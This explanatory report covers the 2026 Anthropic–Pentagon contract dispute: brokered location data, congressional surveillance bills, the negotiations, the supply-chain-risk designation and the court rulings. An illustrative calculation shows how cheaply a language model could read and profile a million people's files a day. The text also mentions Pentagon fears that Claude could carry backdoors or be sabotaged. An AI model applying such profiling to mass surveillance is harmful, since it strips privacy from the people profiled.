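Many phone apps collect and sell their users' locations, and advertising networks collect more location data when they auction ad space. Brokers combine the data and resell it. Two Pentagon agencies have admitted buying data from brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in a 2021 memo that it bought phone-location data from around the world and kept the American data separate. Its staff needed special permission to search the American data, and had searched it five times in two and a half years. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, told Senator Ron Wyden in December 2023 that it bought internet traffic records, including some for connections entirely within the United States. These records show which computers communicated, but not what anyone wrote. The NSA also said it did not buy location data from phones known to be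 in the United States.

These admissions show that purchases happen and that at least one agency restricted them, and five searches are not mass surveillance. Civilian agencies have a worse record. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that immigration, customs and Secret Service officers had used purchased location data without completing legally required privacy reviews. One official had used the data to track coworkers.

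A panel of advisers to the director of national intelligence reported in January 2022 that the intelligence agencies bought a large and growing amount of data but did not know exactly how much. The director's office released the report in June 2023. The panel called the data valuable for intelligence, but warned that buyers can often identify people in supposedly anonymous records and that the information could help someone blackmail, stalk or publicly shame a person. It observed that the government could never have ordered everyone to carry a tracking device, yet smartphones had much the same effect. Amodei was referring to this kind of acknowledgment when he wrote that the intelligence agencies themselves accept that the practice "raises privacy concerns".

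In a policy published in 2024, the director's office told agencies to identify and protect sensitive purchases but did not require a warrant. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) went a little too far in describing a lack of any federal limits on what the government can do with commercially available data, because the 2024 policy and the Pentagon's manual are limits of a sort. But officials wrote both and can withdraw them. Axios also noted that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly prohibit the practice.

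### How scattered records become a profile

A location file usually identifies each phone by an advertising ID, a long string of letters and numbers, instead of a name, and lists where the phone was and when. But a phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to someone who lives there, and property records give the name of the home's owner. The phone's weekday locations suggest an employer. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, found that four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of 1.5 million people's phone records.

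Once an analyst has a name, they can easily add court filings, social media posts, political donations and browsing data with the same advertising ID. The phone may have been at a mosque on Fridays, at a cancer clinic in March and near a protest in June. The analyst can put all of this together even if no single seller revealed all of it.

None of this strictly needs a language model. Ordinary database software can match two lists that share an ID, and intelligence agencies have used such software for years. Models like Claude can help with the parts that used to take a person, such as reading posts and transcripts, deciding whether "Bob Ruiz" and "R. Ruiz-Ortega" are the same man, and summarizing the result in a paragraph. They can also answer vague questions that a keyword search would handle badly, such as which people in a city seem angry about a government policy.

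### An illustrative calculation

These figures are illustrative and do not describe any known program. Suppose an agency has one million files to read each day, each about one person and about 1,500 words long. If an analyst needs five minutes per file, that is five million minutes of work, enough to occupy about 10,400 analysts for an eight-hour day. At $50 an hour each, they would cost the agency about $4.2 million a day.

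A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 2,000 tokens a file, it would read two billion tokens a day. Anthropic's list price for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it released in October 2025, was $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written:

| Step | Tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one million files | 2 billion | $2,000 |
| Writing a 100-token summary of each | 100 million | $500 |
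| Total | 2.1 billion | $2,500 |

Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model released the following month, cost five times as much, so the same work would have cost $12,500. With the small model, the agency could read one file on each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States in under a year, for about $850,000.

The real cost would be higher because the agency would also have to buy the data, run the model on secure servers and pay engineers. The model would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one file in a hundred, analysts would have to check 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, that would take about 104 analysts, still roughly a hundredth of the original staff.

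Congress never had to forbid anyone to read a million files a day, because nobody could afford enough analysts to do it, and a program with 10,000 of them would have been hard to keep secret. This gap in the law is the strongest part of Anthropic's case for a contractual ban. The argument holds even if the Pentagon has good intentions and Parnell told the truth. Officials could sincerely have no interest in mass surveillance in 2026, and their successors could later take it up legally under the same contract.

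But a contractual ban would cover only Claude, so an agency could use another company's model instead. A law would apply to the agency whatever model it used.

### What Congress has done

Amodei has asked Congress to write that law. By early December 2026 it had not done so. The table lists the main proposals.

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get | Passed the House 219–199 in April 2024; the Senate never voted, and the bill died with that Congress |
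| H.R. 8035 | Extend Section 702 unchanged | Not enacted |
| S. 3893 | Renew Section 702 with a warrant requirement for searches about Americans | Not enacted |
| AI Guardrails Act | Ban AI profiling by the Pentagon without a legal basis for each person | Not enacted; its sponsor says the Senate's defense bill includes it |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Ban domestic surveillance of Americans with AI by the Pentagon | Not enacted |

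In April 2024 Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies those countries control, but the US government can still buy such data.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had turned against an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Collection continued because the FISA court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, and the law keeps such approvals in force until they expire, in this case on March 17, 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service.

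In November the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the program, warning that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on what the program collects. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew the program before the new Congress arrives in January. Wyden opposes renewal unless the bill includes major reforms, which he said he had never felt so close to getting.

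One plan is to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described this as a way around a Democratic majority that would probably insist on changes. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, and 26 others wrote to congressional leaders on November 12 to oppose the plan. Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute called it "incomprehensible" to renew the program without a warrant requirement and a ban on buying Americans' data from brokers (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). The question was still open in early December.

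A warrant requirement would protect Americans' messages in the foreign-intelligence collection, but on its own it would do little about Amodei's main example, because an agency could still buy Americans' location records.

The debate also showed how quickly the meaning of "lawful" can change. A few days before the program expired, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, asking him to have the agencies draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. A court might have struck down such an order, but in the meantime a supplier that had agreed to let its product be used for all lawful purposes would have had to follow the government's reading of the law or contest it.

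### The defense bill and military AI

In March, Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan and former CIA analyst, introduced the proposal closest to Anthropic's ban, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. The bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people "in the United States" without an "individualized, articulable legal basis." The ban would apply "regardless of the origin" of the data.

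The bill's wording addresses several problems in this dispute. "Regardless of the origin" covers data from brokers. "Individualized" means the Pentagon would need a reason for surveilling each person, so no one would have to decide how many people make surveillance "mass". "In the United States" covers foreign students as well as citizens. The secretary of defense could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not its limits on surveillance.

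The bill has weaknesses too. It does not define a "legal basis", so an agency might claim that its general authority to collect intelligence was enough. It also forbids the Pentagon to use AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, so an official might escape that clause by naming any other purpose. And it would bind only the Pentagon, which includes the NSA but not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

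Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act in June. The bill would require senior officials to approve high-consequence uses of AI and notify Congress, and would set a policy that AI may support but not replace human judgment in domestic surveillance, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

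Slotkin told NOTUS that her bill was going into the first draft of the Senate's defense bill, which she took as a sign that both parties agreed with it. After the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the defense bill, her office announced that it included her act. She had voted against the defense bill because of its cost and the war in Iran. The committee's own summary mentions "prohibited uses" of AI but does not name surveillance as one of them.

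In June, Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee. It would deny money for AI that the Pentagon uses in domestic surveillance "that would require a warrant" under the Fourth Amendment. Agencies already need a warrant for that surveillance, so the amendment would add a spending ban to the existing rule. Its wording would not cover purchased data, because the Pentagon does not think it needs a warrant to buy data.

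The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, according to Bullis's *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war* (2026). Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-November, negotiators from the two chambers were working on a joint text, and they could still drop or rewrite anything in either version. If they keep Slotkin's language on surveillance, a contract for all lawful purposes will include most of what Anthropic asked the Pentagon for. If they choose something like Foushee's, the Pentagon will still be able to buy the records and have a model read them.

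## What did the Pentagon demand, and why did the talks fail?

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its own limits on military use and let the armed forces use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its two red lines. The talks began in the fall of 2025 and ended in the first week of March 2026, when the Pentagon's negotiator thought the two sides were "very close".

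That negotiator, Emil Michael, had made his name as an aggressive dealmaker at Uber, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026). He and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. The emails became public in a court filing on June 30, 2026, and *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) presented a selection in the Wall Street Journal two days later. Judge Lin also quoted from them in her August order. She ruled for Anthropic, but a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

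### What "all lawful purposes" would have changed

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, dates the Pentagon's demand to September 2025, when the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic saw this as a reversal, because the Pentagon had been using Claude under both bans and, as far as the company knew, nobody at the department had objected.

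Michael remembers the old terms as far more restrictive. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, by the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026), transcribes an interview he gave to the Ruthless podcast in August. In it, Michael said that when he took over the department's AI work, he read the contracts and found "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on using AI for battlefield management and missile defense. He suspected that somebody in the Biden administration had failed to read them. Anthropic's partnership with Palantir did begin in Biden's last months in office, but it was under Trump that the Pentagon began using Claude Gov and signed its own agreement with Anthropic.

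Michael was describing the 25 pages of terms he inherited, and Anthropic later agreed to drop most of them, so his account does not necessarily conflict with Anthropic's two exceptions.

The new wording would have taken away Anthropic's right to object to a lawful use. Suppose a Pentagon unit bought the location records of everyone in a city and had Claude search them for patterns. Under the old terms, the company that ran the platform would probably have breached its contract with Anthropic, even if the purchase and analysis were legal. Under the new terms, Anthropic would have had to argue that one of them was illegal, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already told Congress that it needed no warrant to buy such data. Anthropic would have had even weaker grounds for objecting to uses in weapons, because the main restriction is a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite.

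Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic builds safeguards into Claude itself. A new contract would not have removed them, so the model might still have declined some uses that the contract allowed.

The dispute involved more than GenAI.mil. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records it obtained by suing the government. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed in July 2025 to build AI prototypes for the military, and the Pentagon later amended those agreements to buy more. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a follow-up deal of this kind, which would have put the company's technology on classified networks. Claude was already in classified use through Palantir, so the follow-up was presumably meant to give the Pentagon a more direct arrangement with Anthropic.

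Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the records cast some doubt on the companies' red lines. All four companies had agreed to refine their models for uses that included "autonomous systems", months before Anthropic refused to support autonomous weapons. Her inference is shaky, because an autonomous system can be a supply truck rather than a weapon, and Amodei did not object to research on autonomous weapons. But the records do show that Anthropic had agreed to work closely with the military by briefing officials on future models, joining them in simulated crises and commenting on the department's AI strategy.

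### What Amodei and Michael wrote to each other

The correspondence in the court record begins on December 4, 2025, the day the two sides met about the contract. Ramkumar and colleagues reported that it soon stalled, partly because Amodei fell ill, and that Michael wrote on January 14 to check in after the holidays. Five days earlier, Hegseth had ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts, so Michael would have needed him to relax that order before accepting Anthropic's exceptions.

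The next day, Amodei sent a detailed explanation of his proposed guardrails. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not "second-guessing" the department's expertise in running its operations.

Anthropic gave technical reasons for both limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. For the limit on weapons, it cited Claude's unreliability, as Amodei did in public. For the limit on surveillance, it warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", whereas Amodei objected publicly on principle. The technical objection would apply even to a careful analyst who was trying to obey the law.

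Technical objections leave room for a compromise, because the Pentagon can test a model and Anthropic can improve it. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", a moral objection that no test could settle. Michael seems to have heard mainly the moral argument. He recalled on the podcast that Anthropic's representatives had described the limits as "our moral values" and brought up Claude's constitution, the company's document on how Claude should behave and why. He replied by asking about the US Constitution, and told them that when the Pentagon buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the manufacturer does not tell the Pentagon where to fly it.

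Michael's comparison fairly describes how the military usually buys equipment. Aircraft makers tell customers which speeds and loads are unsafe, and Amodei presented his guardrails in the emails as warnings of that kind. But a commander can exceed an aircraft's limits in an emergency without breaking a contract, and Michael wanted the same freedom with Claude.

By February the two men were arguing over drafts. In an email on the 15th, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei wrote that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

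Publicity made the talks harder. Both men complained in their emails about "noise", and Amodei objected to public statements by "senior administration officials". He was also speaking publicly, in his January essay and in a New York Times interview on February 12. Michael later accused Anthropic of using the private talks for public relations. Hegseth had criticized the company in a January speech without naming it.

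### The missile question

Michael also asked Amodei about a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. He was still telling the story in August as an example of why the military could not work under Anthropic's terms.

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of an exchange between Michael and Amodei. Michael asked whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft the company had proposed would have let its models support missile defense. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said it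 had offered to make missile defense an exception to the ban.

In the fuller version he told on the podcast, Michael first asked about a swarm of drones attacking a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep. AI would pick out the decoys and aim a laser at the real drones. Anthropic's representatives said they could work on that. Michael then asked about a Chinese hypersonic missile that the military had two minutes to destroy, and they told him, "call me". He said 20 people in the room heard the answer, and that some of them, former soldiers, were furious.

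The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) also found that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts". Press reports also differ on the date of the exchange. Albergotti put it in early December, and Michael's court declaration supports him. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at the December 4 meeting that it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. This is probably the same conversation, so December 4 is the best date available.

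It is hard to say who is right about what Amodei said. Michael made his claim in a court declaration and says there were many witnesses, but they were from his side of the negotiations. Both accounts could be partly true. Amodei may have offered to work out an exception with the Pentagon in advance, and Michael may have understood that officers would have to phone for permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

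The drafts matter more than the remark, because the military would have worked under the contract. If Anthropic's spokesman described the drafts accurately, no commander would have had to call anyone before shooting down a missile.

Michael's worry extends to emergencies nobody foresees when drafting a contract. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." CDR Salamander, who served with the international force in Kabul, made the same point. The countries that sent troops to Afghanistan attached conditions to their use, and part of his job was to plan around them. A district might have 2,500 soldiers but only 100 whom commanders could send into combat. Having to remember what each piece of software could be used for would give planners another chance to make a mistake.

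This is a better argument for the Pentagon than the disputed phone call, because it doesn't depend on what Amodei said. But the restrictions in Kabul covered ordinary combat, while Anthropic had narrowed its restrictions to two uses and said it knew of no operation they had obstructed.

### The raid in Venezuela

In January, during the talks, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro. People familiar with the operation told Albergotti that Palantir had used Anthropic's technology in it. An Anthropic employee then asked Palantir what part Claude had played. A senior Palantir executive, alarmed by what sounded like disapproval, told the Pentagon about the question. Anthropic denied that it had expressed any concern.

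Michael described the incident more harshly, writing in a March 2 memorandum that Anthropic's "leadership" had questioned the military's use of its technology during active operations. In a later declaration, he said he meant a comment by one unnamed executive to a software vendor. Lin's order names neither the vendor nor the operation, but the description fits Palantir and the Maduro raid.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and he wrote in the same memorandum that the company's terms "clearly permitted" it. Neither side disputes that before the Pentagon imposed any sanctions, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection.

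Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, so even an innocent question would have had to go through Palantir. Pentagon officials still had some reason to be uneasy, because a supplier that asks about a secret raid may be checking whether its customer followed the rules, and the Pentagon had few alternatives to Claude at the time. Michael later described a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic was and saw the risk of losing access (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

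### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on Tuesday, February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and that none of them had ever raised such concerns or would ever have a veto over the department. He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure. Amodei repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defense. The government does not dispute Heck's account.

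Hegseth ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday (5:01 in press reports) to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies prioritize work it needs for national defense.

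The second threat went further than the contract demand. According to Axios, Hegseth wanted to use the act to make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs, which could have meant training a version of Claude with fewer safeguards. Albergotti thought this was the most likely outcome, because the Pentagon would get Claude without restrictions and Anthropic could save face, having agreed to nothing. He added that the company might sue, arguing that the situation did not justify using the act or that the act did not apply to software.

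The timing probably had to do with the arrival of competitors. Michael said on the podcast that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on this one vendor" and that Hegseth needed time to bring in others. By February 24, a senior official told Albergotti, xAI had already agreed to classified use and other companies were close to doing so. The Pentagon could therefore risk a break that would have been much more damaging in the fall. But one official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

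Amodei refused publicly on Thursday, February 26. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

Amodei was right that the threats fit a contract dispute better than a security problem. They do not strictly contradict each other, since a department can depend on a product and distrust the company that makes it, and such dependence is one reason to worry about a supply chain. But if Hegseth had really feared that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, it would have made little sense to force the company to build him a special version. He also offered to drop both threats if Anthropic signed a contract, although signing would not have reduced the risk of sabotage.

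### The final offers

The Pentagon sent new wording the night before Amodei's statement, but it accepted Anthropic's limits only with qualifications. Anthropic said the new wording made "virtually no progress", according to Fortune. The table shows where the two sides stood at the deadline.

| Issue | Anthropic | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans | An explicit ban in the contract | Already illegal; would accept a limit with qualifications |
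| Fully autonomous weapons | A ban for now, with joint research | Its own policy was enough; would accept a limit with qualifications |
| Missile defense | Allowed in every draft, according to its spokesman | Must not depend on a supplier's permission |
| Most other lawful uses | Allowed | Allowed |
| If the talks failed | Help with the move to another supplier | Supply-chain-risk designation or the Defense Production Act |

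Anthropic and the Pentagon were close on what the military would do with Claude, but they disagreed about whether the Pentagon could change its mind without asking Anthropic. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) similarly concluded from the emails that the dispute was over who decides how the military uses such models. Small changes of wording mattered so much for the same reason. A phrase such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate" would hardly affect the department's current plans, but it would turn Anthropic's ban into a promise that the department could withdraw.

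Michael responded on X to Amodei's statement by calling him "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to personally control the military, Fortune reported. But Amodei had written that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Michael presumably thought the two exceptions contradicted this.

Public pressure was growing on both sides by the morning of the deadline. *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) described military officials demanding that the company bend its ethical policies or risk damage to its business. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and called the decision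 final.

### The talks in March

Amodei rejected the Pentagon's terms on the Thursday before the deadline, and Michael said on the podcast that Anthropic had pulled out that day. But the two men kept exchanging drafts for almost another week, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported on March 5 that Amodei had resumed negotiations.

At the same time, the Pentagon was preparing to formally designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Michael called the company an "unacceptable national security threat" in his March 2 memorandum, and Hegseth's formal determination is dated March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei to say that he had reviewed Anthropic's latest draft with the department's lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. He added that he was running out of time, and he apparently attached new contract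 language. Later that day, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter declaring it a supply-chain risk.

Lin found it difficult to reconcile the email with the memorandum. A negotiator might see no conflict between them if he expected the designation to make Anthropic sign and planned to have it withdrawn afterward. But then the designation would be a bargaining tool, whereas Michael had justified it as protection against a company that might disable or alter its model during a war.

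On March 4, a memo from Amodei to his staff also leaked to The Information, a technology news site. He had written it on February 27, just after OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In it he called the safety measures in that deal "safety theater", accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying, and wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. Semafor reported that the memo infuriated the administration and encouraged officials to carry out their threat.

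The dates do not fit that explanation very well. Hegseth's determination is dated the day before the leak, and Lin found no sign that officials knew of the memo when Hegseth made it. The leak may still help explain why the talks stopped, since Michael was optimistic on the morning of March 4 and by the next day was denying that there were any talks.

Amodei wrote in a blog post that he had had "productive conversations" with the Pentagon over the previous several days. According to Fortune (2026), he said they had discussed ways to serve the department within the two exceptions, and ways to make the transition smooth if that proved impossible. Michael then posted on X that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic. Both statements could be accurate if the talks had ended by then.

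On the All-In podcast on March 6, Michael said he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with Claude, because Anthropic's constitution, culture and staff might have given the model a "policy bias". He did not object to Boeing using it to build commercial jets. His complaint was about how Anthropic trains Claude, so new contract language would not have resolved it, even if Anthropic had dropped both red lines.

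Three weeks later, many people at Anthropic and among Amodei's advisers still believed they had come "within inches of a deal", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They were urging him and the Pentagon to quietly revive the talks.

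## How did the government punish Anthropic, and what have the courts ruled?

The Trump administration took three measures against Anthropic between February 27 and March 3, 2026. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Lin in California ruled against the government on all three measures, but in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law. As of early December, the Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its systems.

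### The three measures

In a post on Truth Social, Trump told all federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology and said the government would not deal with the company again. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. He cited no law that gave him this power. The order applied even to agencies with no part in defense. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could not have used Claude to design its website.

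Agencies began to obey within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that Friday, and the General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform for other agencies. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed early the next week.

Hegseth's ban was the measure that restricted private business the most. He wrote on X that no company that does business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, to stop hosting Claude for anyone. A company that made boots for the army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to give up either Claude or its army contract.

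Hegseth cited no law either. At a hearing on March 24, a government lawyer agreed that he knew of no statute authorizing the ban and that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer said, "I don't know." The government nevertheless refused to consent to a court order against it. The ban still mattered in practice, because law firms were already telling clients to review their ties with Anthropic. Lin later pointed out that the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it.

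The formal designation was much narrower. Hegseth signed it on March 3, and Anthropic received two letters the next day, one under each law. The first letter barred the company from supplying, directly or as a subcontractor, the Pentagon's national security systems, which are computer systems used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and the command of troops. Government lawyers told Lin that under this letter a contractor could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They said it could even use an ordinary license for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a military system.

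### The two supply-chain laws

Congress passed the first law, now section 3252 of Title 10, as part of the defense act for 2011. Senators worried that the globalization of the computer industry had left military networks open to attack. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system to spy on or disrupt it. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described such adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". According to Lin, the government had never before applied the designation to an American company.

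The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, specifically section 4713 of Title 41. In the Washington court's September opinion, collected by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Gregory Katsas explained that the section covers the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, called it "rarely used".

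| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies use |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning the supplier first | Not required | Required, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
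| Where to challenge it | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Section 3252 requires checks inside the government instead of a warning to the company. The secretary must consult procurement officials and tell Congress which milder measures the department considered and why they would not be enough. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Section 4713 would normally have required Hegseth to hear from Anthropic before deciding. He notified the company a day after he decided, so he needed the exception for urgent cases.

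Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because no single court could hear all its claims, as the last row of the table shows. Under a law passed by Congress, only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington, can hear challenges under section 4713. That court could not also hear challenges to Trump's order or the other designation, so Anthropic filed the second case in the Northern District of California, a federal trial court.

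### The March injunction

In California, Anthropic made three main claims. The first was that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government does not have to buy from its critics, but it may not use its power to punish them for what they say. A critic must show that the speech was protected, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same even without the speech.

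The second claim was about due process. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must usually tell people the case against them and hear their answer before it takes away their liberty or property. A damaged reputation is enough for a due process claim only when the government also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts.

Anthropic's third claim relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The Act requires an agency to stay within its powers, follow set procedures and give a real reason that fits the evidence. A decision without such a reason is "arbitrary and capricious", and a court can cancel it.

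Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. At that stage, Anthropic only had to show that it would probably win its case, that it would otherwise suffer harm no later judgment could repair, and that an injunction was fair to both sides and in the public interest.

Lin's main evidence on the government's motives was Michael's March 2 memorandum, in which he gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. She called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and found that they probably also violated due process and the procurement law. Michael had warned that Claude might contain backdoors that would give Anthropic hidden access, but the government's lawyer knew of no evidence that the company could change a model without the Pentagon's consent.

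As evidence of harm, Anthropic showed that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the measures and that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled. It had expected government business to bring in several hundred million dollars a year.

The injunction stopped the government from carrying out any of the three measures, apart from the designation under section 4713, and restored the situation that existed before Trump's post. Lin delayed it for seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask the higher court for an emergency suspension. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

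### The April refusal in Washington

Anthropic had meanwhile asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, an order suspending the second designation until the judges decided whether it was lawful. It pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it, which made little sense if the model was dangerous. It also offered evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

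On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to block the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation of Anthropic. They wrote that the "equitable balance here cuts in favor of the government", in a four-page ruling quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records, against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during a war. They agreed to expedite the case and set the argument for May 19.

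Lin had looked closely at whether Anthropic was likely to win, while the Washington judges gave most weight to the risk of interfering during the war with Iran, so the two courts had not yet contradicted each other. When the Financial Times published its interview with Amodei later in April, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under section 4713, but the rest of the government was free to use it.

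### The Pentagon's defense over the summer

Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to reconsider the designation. On June 4, it told the Washington court that it had received the Pentagon's decision. The Pentagon presumably kept the designation, because Anthropic soon had a second petition before the court. The judges combined the two petitions on June 24.

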